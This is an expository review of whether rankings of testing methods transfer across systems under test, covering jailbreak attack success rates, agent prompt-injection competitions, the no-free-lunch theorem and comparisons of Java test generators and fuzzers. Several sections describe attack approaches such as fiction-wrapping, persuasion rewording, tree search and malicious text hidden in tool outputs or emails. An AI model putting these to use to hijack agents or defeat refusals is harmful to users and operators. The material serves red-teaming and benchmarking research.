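# Do Rankings of AI Testing Methods Transfer Across Systems Under Test?

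## What it means for a ranking of testing methods to transfer

Engineers test software and AI systems by running them on inputs chosen to make them fail, and they have many methods for finding such inputs. For an ordinary program, a test generator may alter valid files until one causes a crash. For self-driving software, a search algorithm may rearrange simulated traffic until the car hits something. For a language model, a jailbreak attack rewords or disguises a harmful request until the model stops refusing it. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with older ones on one or a few systems and report which exposed the most failures. Other people then use the winner on systems that weren't in the comparison.

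*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical team that tries two jailbreak attacks on one system. The old attack succeeds on 40% of requests and the new one on 65%. The new attack had the higher success rate in this experiment, but the two percentages alone do not support the conclusion that it is the better attack. That conclusion is an inference that needs an argument, much like a doctor's inference from the patients in a trial to patients in general.

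### The method-by-system table

The results of comparing testing methods across systems fit in a table with a row for each method, a column for each system under test and a score in each cell. A testing method is a procedure that produces test inputs, not any single input it produces. A system under test is a program, model or agent in one stated configuration. For a language model, the configuration includes the operator's standing instructions, the limit on response length and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Strictly, the same model at a different temperature is a different system under test and needs its own column.

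Jailbreak attacks are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), which depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of the calculation. The tester allows up to K responses, the attempt budget, for each of n harmful requests and passes them to the judge. A request counts as broken if at least one response succeeds, and the ASR is the number of broken requests divided by n. Some studies instead divide successes by attempts and also call the result ASR. Changing the judge or the budget can reorder a table's rows even when the systems stay the same, so a table is easiest to interpret when both are fixed.

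Here is an invented table, with scores as percentages.

| Method | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33.3 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 20 | 16.7 |

The methods rank A, B, C on systems 1 and 2, although every score is ten points lower on system 2 than on system 1. They rank B, C, A on system 3.

### Same attack, same score, same order

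"It transfers" can mean that an input that works on one system also works on another (attack transfer), that a method gets the same score on both, or that the methods rank in the same order on both (rank transfer). Each of these can hold while the others fail.

The most direct measurements of transfer are for attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful inputs on every model in the competition. The 44 inputs that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the inputs that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attack transfer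 between two models can therefore differ by direction, whereas agreement between two rankings is the same in both directions. Attack transfer rates also need to be compared with a baseline below 100%, because many inputs failed when rerun on the model they had originally broken.

Inputs can transfer across systems even when the ranking of methods changes. In the same competition, 63 nearly identical inputs built on one template covered 21 of the 41 test scenarios and nine models. But Dziemian and colleagues also ranked strategies across all attempts, separately for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen, and the three top-three lists shared only one strategy. These rankings are rough because participants chose their own strategies and targets, but they show that one can infer little about the order of methods from how widely a template transfers.

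*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which the methods rank in the same order on every model even though their scores and the models' weak spots differ. In tests on three Anthropic models, the tree search family of attacks, which revise their prompts in response to the model's answers, outperformed the persuasion family, which reword the request once, on all three.

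| Model | Tree search | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% |

The requests that succeeded were largely different across the three models. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, Fable 5 on misinformation, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. An order of two methods is a limited ranking, and the exact gaps are uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Still, a tester who knew only that the order had held would miss the most useful fact in the table, that a single low-effort rewording had become almost as effective as a full search.

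An attack can also score about the same on two models but rank differently among the attacks tested. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests for each pairing of attack and model. One of their three judges was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each response was. By its ratings, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 30% of requests against Llama 2 and 32% against Vicuna, which ranked it first of the eight on Llama 2 but seventh on Vicuna.

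The best-known case of a ranking that held while scores changed comes from research on image classifiers, which ranked classifiers across test sets rather than testing methods across systems. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, classifiers scored about 11 to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. From this and later studies, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) conclude in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better, but not claims about how accurate any of them will be elsewhere. The ImageNet result is not evidence that rankings of attacks and test generators also transfer, because a new set of photographs collected the same way is a much milder change than a new model with different safety training.

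### Kendall's tau and regret

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of methods ranked in the same order on both systems, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. In the invented table, the rankings on systems 1 and 2 agree on all three pairs, so tau is 1. On systems 1 and 3, B beats C both times, but the order of A and B and the order of A and C are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

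Real tables of results contain ties, often because several methods score zero, and this simple version counts a tied pair as neither an agreement nor a disagreement. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, again using the language-model judge's ratings, nine of the 28 pairs of attacks have the same order on Llama 2 and Vicuna, fifteen have opposite orders, and four are tied on at least one of the models, which gives a tau of about −0.2. The statistic is common in machine learning. For example, *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for learning methods on tables that contain text, uses it to compare rankings from different sets of data.

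Tau ignores how far apart the scores are, while regret takes this into account. Regret on a system is the best score any method in the table gets on it, minus the score of the method the tester used. A tester who picks A because it scored best on system 1 has zero regret on system 2. On system 3, A finds failures on 10% of requests and B finds them on 30%, so the tester's regret is 20 percentage points.

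The two measures can give conflicting results. In one table from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the study that rebuilt the test set, the top two classifiers swap places on the new images. The old winner's accuracy is 95.6% and the new winner's is 95.7%, so keeping the old choice gives a regret of only 0.1 points. Regret is much larger if a tester chooses the fiction-based attack for Vicuna because it won on Llama 2. That attack reaches 32% on Vicuna, while a persuasion attack reaches 100%, so the regret is 68 points.

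An average over systems does not show these differences. In the invented table, method A has the best average but is the worst of the three methods for system 3.

### Why only an interaction can reorder methods

A score in the table splits into four parts:

score = overall mean + method effect + system effect + interaction

The method effect is how far a method's average lies above or below the overall mean, and the system effect is the same thing for a system. In the invented table the overall mean is 30. Method A has an effect of +10 and system 3 an effect of −10, so with nothing else going on A would score 30 on system 3. It scores 10. The missing 20 points are the interaction, the part that belongs to this pairing of method and system. The same sum for every cell gives:

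| Method | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | −20 |
| B | −3.3 | −3.3 | +6.7 |
| C | −6.7 | −6.7 | +13.3 |

The overall mean and the system effect are part of both A's and B's scores on system 3, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A's method effect is 6.7 points higher than B's, but its interaction is 26.7 points lower, so A scores 20 points below B. A system that is equally harder to break with every method lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change their order. Only the interaction can change the order, and only if the difference in interaction is larger than the gap in method effects. C also gains on B on system 3, but only enough to shrink B's lead from 20 points to 10.

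The size of an interaction between method and system depends on the scale of the scores. If every method scored half as much on one system as on another, the ranking would stay the same, but subtracting scores would still show an interaction because the gaps between methods would also be halved. A reversal in the ranking, however, can't be removed by any rescaling that keeps larger scores larger.

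Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, report a real table that is almost all interaction, meaning that the difference between methods depends mostly on the model tested. They gave 13 language models access to a software tool and hid the same malicious text either in the tool's output or in its written description. If each hiding place counts as a method, the two methods have similar average success rates, 37.5% through the output and 31.5% through the description, but they differ greatly on individual models. Against GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded 54.9% of the time through the output and 6.8% through the description. Against Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 8.8% and 74.6%. Adding a term for the pairing of language model and hiding place to a statistical model of 6,830 attempts improved the fit by far more than chance could plausibly explain.

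In smaller tables, the leftover variation that looks like an interaction is partly chance. With 50 requests per cell, one request changes the result by two percentage points. Separating chance from a real interaction takes repeated measurements. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides them for 150 small language models, built from 25 collections of training text. Each collection was used for three runs of pretraining, the long first phase of training. These runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of its data. Each resulting model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. The choice of text accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model broke, which is a system effect, but it had little to do with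 which prompts broke the model. Which prompts worked depended mostly on the individual pretraining run, so two models with the same data and the same safety training can still differ in their interactions.

### Choosing tests for a new model

A new model's column in the table is empty. Filling it by running every method is safe but expensive. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises such as ciphers against each of two models, and got 80 confirmed successes from one and 17 from the other. A planned run of another attack family against Fable 5.1 stopped because of its cost. It is cheaper to assume the methods rank in the same order as on other models, or to compare them on a proxy model, which *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) defines as an accessible model that is the attacker's best guess at something close to the target.

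The results may not show that the borrowed ranking is wrong. A tester who runs A on system 3 sees a success rate of 10% and may well conclude that the system is robust. Regret here consists of the failures that another method on the list would have found before release.

How much of a ranking has to hold depends on how the tester will use it. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, separate three questions about a ranking under new conditions: whether a given alternative keeps its place, whether the top few stay the same, and whether the whole order does. A tester who can use only one method cares about a special case of the first question, whether the winner still wins. The winner can change even when most of the order holds. In the ImageNet table with the swapped leaders, only four of the 78 pairs among the first thirteen classifiers change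 order, a tau of about 0.9, but one of those is the top pair.

The same pattern is stronger for jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 templates on each of their models. Models from different pretraining runs on the same text agreed on the best template in only 27% of pairs, but a lead of more than 20 points between any two templates reversed only 8.9% of the time. With 91 candidates, several are usually close to the top, and small differences decide which comes first. Some of the disagreement is noise, since even models from the same pretraining run agreed on the best template in only 67% of pairs.

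If a tester can afford to run two or three methods, the best method on the new system only has to be among the top two or three on the old one. Between systems 1 and 3 of the invented table, the winner changes, the top two change from A and B to B and C, and tau is negative. But a tester who ran both A and B on system 3, each with its full budget, would have had no regret, because B is the best method there.

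## What the no-free-lunch theorem proves about testing methods

Without assuming something about the systems, a tester has no guarantee that the method that won on other systems will also win on a new one. This follows from the best-known mathematical result on the subject. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods have the same average performance over all possible problems. Testing is a search for inputs that cause failures, so the theorem applies to testing methods too, within limits that people who cite it often leave out.

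### The theorem and its assumptions

Let X be the set of possible test inputs and Y the set of possible results. A result may be a pass or fail, or a score such as how close a simulated car came to a collision. In the theorem, a system under test is a table f that gives one result for every input. There are |Y|^|X| such tables, where |X| is the number of inputs and |Y| is the number of possible results. A testing method is a rule that takes the inputs tried so far, with their results, and returns an input not yet tried.

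After m tests, a method has produced an ordered list of m results, d. For any two methods a and b and any list d, the theorem is:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

Both sums run over every possible table f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces the list d on table f. If a method uses no randomness, this probability is 0 or 1, so each side counts the systems on which its method produces d. Wolpert and Macready show that the result also holds for randomised methods.

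The theorem has four assumptions:

- X and Y are finite, which is true of anything that runs on a digital computer.
- No method repeats an input, or at least only distinct inputs count.
- The score depends only on the list of results. Running time doesn't enter into it, and a method that reads the program's source code is outside the theorem.
- Every possible table has equal weight in the average.

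The second and third assumptions leave out some real differences between methods. *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (Radcliffe and Surry, 1995) points out that most search methods in practical use revisit old points, so a designer can improve them without knowing anything about the problem. If a program always responds the same way to the same input, a test generator can only gain by not rerunning old inputs. A generator that runs twice as many tests per hour has an advantage on every program. The theorem does not prevent a ranking based on such advantages from transferring.

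### Why the averages are equal

The proof adds one test at a time. A method has no results before its first test, so it chooses the same first input for every system. Each possible result appears at that input in the same number of tables, |Y|^(|X|−1).

Suppose that every list of m results arises on equally many tables. The tables that produce a given list agree on the m inputs already tried and include every combination of results on the other inputs. These tables split evenly among the possible results for whichever untried input the method picks next. Every list of m + 1 results therefore also arises on equally many tables, whatever the method.

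With four inputs and pass-or-fail results, for example, there are 16 possible tables of results, and every method gets "pass, then fail" on its first two tests for exactly four of them. A good method and a foolish one produce the same collection of lists, but on different systems, so any score computed from the lists has the same average for both. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of a search for low values that always moves towards higher ones. Averaged over all possible problems, it does as well as a search that moves towards lower ones.

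### Four inputs, two failures

Suppose a tester knows that exactly two of four inputs fail. That leaves six possible systems, and any first test finds a failure in three of them. The table shows how many tests each of two methods needs to find its first failure. Each method tries the inputs in a fixed order.

| Failing inputs | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 2, 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
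| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.67 |

In the first three systems, the failing inputs are next to each other. Starting with input 2 finds a failure on the first test in two of these systems, while starting with input 1 does so in only one. On average, the order that starts with input 2 needs 1.33 tests to find a failure, and the order that starts with input 1 needs 2. These averages are reversed on the remaining systems. A tester who compared the two methods on the systems with adjacent failures and then used the winner on the others would have picked the worse one.

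When scores are split into a method effect, a system effect and an interaction, the method effects over all six systems are zero, so any difference between the two methods on a particular system is interaction.

Two orders can have the same average but different numbers of wins. In the table, the second order wins on three systems and the first on two, but one of the first order's wins is by two tests. Radcliffe and Surry give a stranger example that compares three fixed orders, A, B and C, on all eight yes-or-no functions of three points. All three have the same average, but B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each winning on three functions and losing on two. A leaderboard that counts head-to-head wins can therefore show differences that don't appear in the averages.

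### Which sets of systems make all methods tie

The original theorem applies only to the full set of 16 tables, so it doesn't explain why the methods also tie on the six systems with two failures. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the sharper result that does in 2001. Igel and Toussaint restate it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All methods tie on a set of equally likely systems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which input gets which result in any system in the set gives a system that is also in the set. The set of six systems is closed under permutation, but the set of three with adjacent failures is not, because swapping the results of inputs 2 and 3 turns a system that fails on 1 and 2 into one that fails on 1 and 3.

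Closure stops a method from learning where to look. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that in a closed set every arrangement of the remaining results stays equally likely, even if the searcher knows how many passes and failures are left. Among the six systems, if input 1 passes, each of the other three inputs has the same two-in-three chance of failing. Among the three adjacent systems, that result means input 3 is certain to fail.

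Igel and Toussaint also showed that when some systems are more likely than others, methods still tie as long as any two systems with the same counts of each result are equally likely. With pass-or-fail results, for example, systems with few failures could be a thousand times as common as systems with many, and no method would gain an advantage if the failures were equally likely to be anywhere. To prefer one method, a tester therefore needs information about where failures tend to be, not just how many there are.

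Very few of the possible sets of systems are closed. Igel and Toussaint derived a formula for the number of closed sets in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With four inputs and pass-or-fail results, a closed set must contain either all or none of the systems with a given number of failures. There are five possible numbers of failures, from 0 to 4, so 2^5 − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of systems are closed. With eight inputs, 511 of about 10^77 sets are closed.

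This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because real problems aren't chosen by picking a set at random. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, repeats Whitley and Watson's objection that any particular set of problems is extremely unlikely in advance, including the set people really face.

Igel and Toussaint's second argument is better because it depends on a property we can check. Suppose some inputs are neighbours, such as two traffic scenarios that differ by a metre in one car's starting position. If no system in a set jumps from its best possible score to its worst between neighbours, the set is not closed, because shuffling a system's scores among the inputs would produce such jumps.

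One method can beat another on a set that is not closed, but that alone doesn't identify the better method. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions...*, showed that the tie also breaks when the functions have sufficiently short descriptions. Even then, sensible methods don't always win, as a counterexample described by McDermott shows. It starts with a function on which moving towards good values works well, and swaps the values of its best and worst points. The new function is hardly more complicated, but a search that moves towards bad values does well on it, and the two searches tie across the two functions.

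Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested all 24 fixed orders of four inputs on all 16 tables. The orders tied, as the theorem requires. Sroka then built two other benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same tables, which gave stable rankings. Because the methods were the same, the rankings came entirely from the choice of benchmark.

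### Performance as a match between method and systems

Wolpert and Macready also give a formula for the case where some systems are more likely than others. If P(f) is the probability that the tester faces system f, then:

P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) × P(f)

This is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The first list describes only the method, and the second describes only the world. A method does well if its list has large entries for the likely systems.

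In the four-input example, the first test's results form a vector with one entry for each of the six systems, in the order of the table. An entry is 1 if the test finds a failure and 0 otherwise. Starting with input 1 gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and starting with input 2 gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). If every system has probability 1/6, the inner product of each vector with the system probabilities is 1/2. If the three adjacent systems have probability 1/3 each and the others have probability zero, the inner products are 1/3 for input 1 and 2/3 for input 2.

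*What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean* (Wolpert, 2012) applies a related theorem about learning from data to track records. In its example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will start winning. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two observers do equally well, even if Jones always proposes random search. A past ranking supports a prediction only if we assume something about how future problems relate to past ones.

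McDermott doesn't dispute the mathematics but objects to a lesson that Wolpert and Macready draw from it, that structure in the problems justifies choosing an algorithm only if someone knows that structure and builds it into the algorithm. McDermott replies that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. Researchers have kept general-purpose algorithms that worked and dropped those that didn't, so the survivors may already suit the problems people care about. McDermott also thinks the world must have usable structure, since living things could not have evolved without it.

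Wolpert and McDermott are partly answering different questions. Wolpert asks what would justify a prediction without any assumptions, while McDermott asks what is likely to be true of real problems. A tester can accept both answers. Wolpert (2020) notes that hardly any scientist would refuse to judge methods by their results on fresh data, although no theorem justifies the practice without an assumption. General structure in the world is a reason to expect good methods to beat random search, but that is a much weaker claim than that the same one of eight jailbreak attacks will be best on two models.

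### Does "no free lunch" mean that rankings cannot transfer?

The theorem implies that one testing method can be the best across all systems only under assumptions about those systems. This supports Wolpert and Macready's warning to be "very wary" of generalising from a few sample problems. It doesn't support the conclusion that a ranking found on some systems will fail on others, although people often draw that conclusion and the warning comes close to encouraging it.

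If all six systems in the example were equally likely and two were drawn independently, the ranking of the two methods would be the same on both systems in 13 of the 36 possible draws and reversed in 12. In the other 11, the methods would tie on at least one system. If only the adjacent systems occur, the second order never loses. Both situations are consistent with the theorem, so it can't be used to determine how often rankings reverse between real systems.

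There is also good evidence that real systems do not resemble uniform draws from all tables. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the inputs that had broken the most robust model often worked on the others too. This overlap would be very unlikely if each model's failures were scattered arbitrarily over all possible texts.

It is also a mistake to infer the theorem from ranking reversals. McDermott quotes a traffic-simulation study by Ciuffo and Punzo, who found that the performance of their algorithms differed considerably across 42 experiments and wrote that this "proves the validity of NFL theorems in our field". The theorem does not constrain results from so few experiments, and it needs no experimental support because it has a mathematical proof. Different winners on different systems are evidence of an interaction between method and system among the systems tested.

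McDermott adds that the theorem applies only to problems with the same set of inputs, so it can't be used to infer how a method will perform on driving scenarios from its success on image classifiers. There may be other good reasons to expect a ranking to change between the two.

*Searching for a Practical Evidence of the No Free Lunch Theorems* (Oltean, 2021; first published in 2004) illustrates how rankings can reverse. Oltean used an evolutionary algorithm to find functions on which one chosen search method would beat another. In the larger test, each function assigned one of 256 values to each of 65,536 inputs, so there were about 10^157,826 possible functions. The test compared sixteen simple evolutionary searches that differed in how many bits they changed at each step. The one that changed all sixteen bits behaved like random search.

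For every pair of search methods, Oltean needed ten generations to evolve functions that favoured each method over the other. The largest average gap, 583 on Oltean's scale, favoured random search over a search that changed one bit at a time. The best functions evolved to favour the one-bit search over random search gave a gap of 284.

Oltean's smaller test, which allowed only short formulas in one variable built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, had a different result. Oltean compared three pairs of methods and tried to breed a function in favour of each method. For two of the pairs, this worked for only one method, and the best result for the other was a flat function on which both tied. This is weak evidence because a longer search might have found reversals, but it fits the theory that reversals are easy to find among arbitrary tables and can be much harder to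 find in a narrow class of functions. Neither test shows how often functions like these occur in real software.

### How software-testing papers use the theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorem*, Yoo's slides for a course on AI-based software engineering, opens with Wolpert and Macready's statement that if an algorithm performs well on one class of problems, it must perform worse on all the remaining ones. The statement is correct, but "all the remaining ones" means every other function on the same inputs, and nearly all of those are structureless tables that no programmer would write. A student could easily take the phrase to mean all other programs.

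*Online GANs for Automatic Performance Testing* (2021), a paper on generating tests that expose slow software, cites the theorem as the first issue facing search-based methods. It correctly states that all search methods, including random search, perform equally well over all possible optimisation problems taken together. Performance testing covers only a small part of those problems, so the theorem gives no reason to expect random search to match a guided method there.

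Arcuri and Fraser are more careful about the theorem's limits in *On Parameter Tuning in Search Based Software Engineering*. They cite it to show that no setting of a test generator's parameters can be best for every problem, but point out that this holds only over all possible problems. Software testing is a subset of those, and good settings may exist for it. To find out, they ran more than a million experiments on 20 Java classes. Their conclusions about tuning come from those experiments and do not depend on the theorem.

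## Test generators and fuzzers compared across ordinary programs

The no-free-lunch theorem does not determine how often rankings reverse on real programs, so the only way to find out is to run the methods and count the reversals. Software engineers have done this on hundreds of programs for unit test generators and fuzzers. Unit test generators write tests that each exercise one small part of a program, while fuzzers feed a program random or altered inputs until it crashes.

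### How a search finds unit tests

A unit test for a Java class is a short sequence of calls to that class. A search-based generator starts with random tests, runs them and gives each a fitness score based on coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. The usual target is a branch, one of the two ways a program can go at an if-statement. A test that misses a branch still gets a score for how close it came, based on how many earlier decisions kept it away from the branch and how far the values were from meeting the condition. If a branch needs x to equal 42, a test with x = 40 scores better than one with x = 10. The generator keeps the better tests, swaps parts between them, makes small random changes and repeats until time runs out. Many generators also save every test that reaches something new in an archive, so the search can concentrate on what the tests have not yet reached.

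This guidance disappears when a condition is simply true or false, because no test comes closer than another to satisfying it. On code full of such conditions, a guided search has little advantage over random sampling.

### Fifteen algorithms on 308 Java classes

*An empirical evaluation of evolutionary algorithms for unit test suite generation* (Campos, Ge and colleagues, 2018) compared thirteen evolutionary algorithms and two random methods. All fifteen ran inside the same tool, EvoSuite, so differences in programming quality could not affect the ranking. The researchers started with 346 non-trivial classes from 117 open-source projects. They used 34 to choose settings, dropped four that crashed the tool and compared the methods on the other 308. Each method had one minute per class, and they repeated every run 30 times. They compared the methods once with branch coverage as the only goal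 and once with eight kinds of coverage together.

They scored coverage on a relative scale, where 0 is the worst result of any run on a class and 100% is the best. Here are the averages for six of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Branch coverage only | Eight kinds of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DynaMOSA | 82% | 86% |
| MOSA | 82% | 81% |
| Simple evolutionary algorithm | 81% | 77% |
| MIO | 75% | 71% |
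| Random search | 73% | 64% |
| Random testing | 69% | 45% |

MOSA treats every branch as a separate goal. DynaMOSA does the same but postpones branches that depend on others it hasn't reached yet. Campos and colleagues recommend DynaMOSA, but note that no algorithm is clearly superior in all cases. With branch coverage as the only goal, DynaMOSA was significantly better than every other algorithm on 21 classes. Six other algorithms did so on a combined 13 classes. On the remaining 274 classes, no algorithm did.

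Although there was no sole winner, the order rarely reversed when Campos and colleagues compared DynaMOSA class by class with its three closest relatives, MOSA, MIO and LIPS. In 924 comparisons, DynaMOSA was significantly better in 391 and significantly worse in 31, with no significant difference in the other 502. A developer who chooses DynaMOSA for a similar Java class will often do no better than with one of the other three, but will seldom do worse.

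Larger changes in the task had larger effects on the algorithms' ranking. When branch coverage was the only goal, random search had a higher average than four of the thirteen evolutionary algorithms. With eight kinds of coverage, it beat only one of the twelve that could run. Arcuri had found MIO better than MOSA at generating system tests, which exercise a whole program, but Campos and colleagues found MOSA better for unit tests. They conjecture that system tests take longer to run and have more goals, which would favour MIO because it works with small groups of candidates.

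Harman and McMinn's earlier comparison of local and global search on real programs also found that each suited some problems. A local search, such as hill climbing, improves one candidate by small steps, while a global search, such as a genetic algorithm, works on many scattered candidates at once. Campos and colleagues report that the simpler searches often did better in that work, but that other studies found evolutionary algorithms better suited to more complex tasks, such as testing models built in the engineering tool Simulink.

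### Settings tuned on other programs

The question of transfer also applies to an algorithm's settings, such as how many candidates it keeps at a time. In their million experiments with EvoSuite, Arcuri and Fraser found that settings could make a large difference. The usual defaults did reasonably well but were far from the best choice for individual classes. Settings tuned on a small sample of classes could overfit and do worse than the defaults on others.

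Campos and colleagues tuned all their algorithms on the 34 classes they had set aside, trying 61 configurations. The standard genetic algorithm did best with 10 candidates when the target was branch coverage alone, and with 100 when it was eight kinds of coverage. MIO starts out close to random search and later concentrates on promising tests. It did best with one kind of coverage if it never made that switch, and with eight if it switched after a quarter of the time. A comparison that used settings tuned for one task could therefore rank the algorithms wrongly for the other.

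### Predicting the winner from a program's features

If the best method depends on the program, a tester would like to predict it without running every method. Instance space analysis, which Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues first developed for other optimisation problems, is an attempt to do this. Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023), in *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, applied it to six test generators and about 1,100 Java classes. Each generator had two minutes per class and ten runs. The analysis has four steps:

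1. Measure features of each class. The researchers started with 76, including its length, how deeply its if-statements and loops are nested, and how many other classes it depends on. They removed features that were redundant or barely related to coverage, which left nine.
2. Place every class on a plane, so that similar classes are close together and both the features and the coverage scores change as steadily as possible from one side to the other.
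3. Mark each generator's footprint, the region where it does well. Here, "well" means coverage within 5% of the best generator's on that class.
4. Measure the same features of a new class, find its position on the plane and see which footprints contain it.

The second step is a small piece of linear algebra. F is a table with the feature values of every class, and Y is a table with the generators' coverage. The method looks for a matrix A that turns the features into two coordinates per class, Z = AF, together with matrices B and C that minimise

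‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖²

The first term measures the error in reproducing the original features from the two coordinates, and the second measures the error in reproducing the coverage. Including coverage makes the map useful for comparing generators, since a map built from features alone might separate classes by differences unrelated to testing.

The researchers drew a generator's footprint by outlining dense clusters of classes on which the generator did well. They measured the footprint's area as a share of the occupied plane, and its purity as the share of classes inside it on which the generator did well.

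| Generator | Area where it does well | Purity | Area where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSA | 63.7% | 83.9% | 24.9% |
| DynaMOSA | 48.1% | 85.0% | 1.6% |
| Whole-suite search with archive | 43.2% | 80.9% | 1.6% |
| MIO | 33.5% | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| Basic genetic algorithm | 3.8% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Random testing | 1.3% | 94.4% | 0% |

MOSA comes out ahead of DynaMOSA here, although Campos and colleagues ranked them the other way round. The two rankings use different measures. An average over classes weights every class equally, whereas an area weights every part of the plane equally, including parts with few classes. When two footprints overlap, the method also assigns the overlap to the purer one, so small differences in purity can become large differences in area. Neelofar and colleagues do point to a real difference in one region, which MOSA's footprint covers and DynaMOSA's does not.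 The classes there come from Commons Collections, an open-source library of data structures, and depend on many other classes. The classes in their study also contained little deep nesting, which is where DynaMOSA's way of ordering its goals should help most.

The features that mattered most were the number of other classes a class depends on, its length, its number of error-handling blocks and the average length of the paths through its code. These features are better for predicting which classes are hard to test than which generator will achieve the highest coverage. The correlation between dependence on other classes and coverage was between −0.53 and −0.57 for all six generators, so having many dependencies lowers coverage by similar amounts for each of them. This is mostly a system effect, and only an interaction can change the generators' order. The correlation between length and coverage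 varied slightly more, from −0.40 for whole-suite search to −0.49 for random testing.

The map most clearly predicts that random testing and the basic genetic algorithm will keep up with the other generators only on small, simple classes. It is uncertain how well the map could be used to choose among the four stronger generators. The researchers calculated the encouraging purity figures on the same classes they had used to draw the footprints, and they give no success rate for predicting the winner on new classes.

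### Fuzzer rankings by coverage and by bugs

A fuzzer usually starts from a set of valid files, called seeds, and changes them at random. Most current fuzzers keep a changed file if it reaches new code, and later change it further. Because bugs are rare, researchers often rank fuzzers by coverage, meaning how much of the program's code they run, rather than by the number of bugs they find. They reason that a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs.

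Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether ranking fuzzers by coverage agrees with ranking them by bugs found. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing. Software and two engineers reduced the resulting 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. Coverage and bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, but the two rankings had an agreement of only 0.50.

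The two numbers are compatible because they compare different things. The correlation follows one fuzzer on one program over time, and both its coverage and its bug count rise as it runs. The agreement compares different fuzzers at the end. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau but depends on how many places each method moves:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is a method's change in position and n is the number of methods. When the ranking changes from A, B, C to B, C, A, Spearman's measure is −0.5 and tau is −1/3, so their values are not directly comparable.

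Böhme and colleagues ranked fuzzers in two ways on the same programs. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking on some programs holds on others. They reused the earlier data for nine fuzzers on 16 targets (programs or single entry points into them) from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. They also ran eight fuzzers on 18 targets from Magma, a collection of programs into which its creators had put back 138 old bugs. They compared the fuzzer rankings between individual targets, and then between random halves of each set of targets.

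| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on one target and on another | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Bugs on one target and on another | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Coverage on one half and on the other | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on one half and on the other | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

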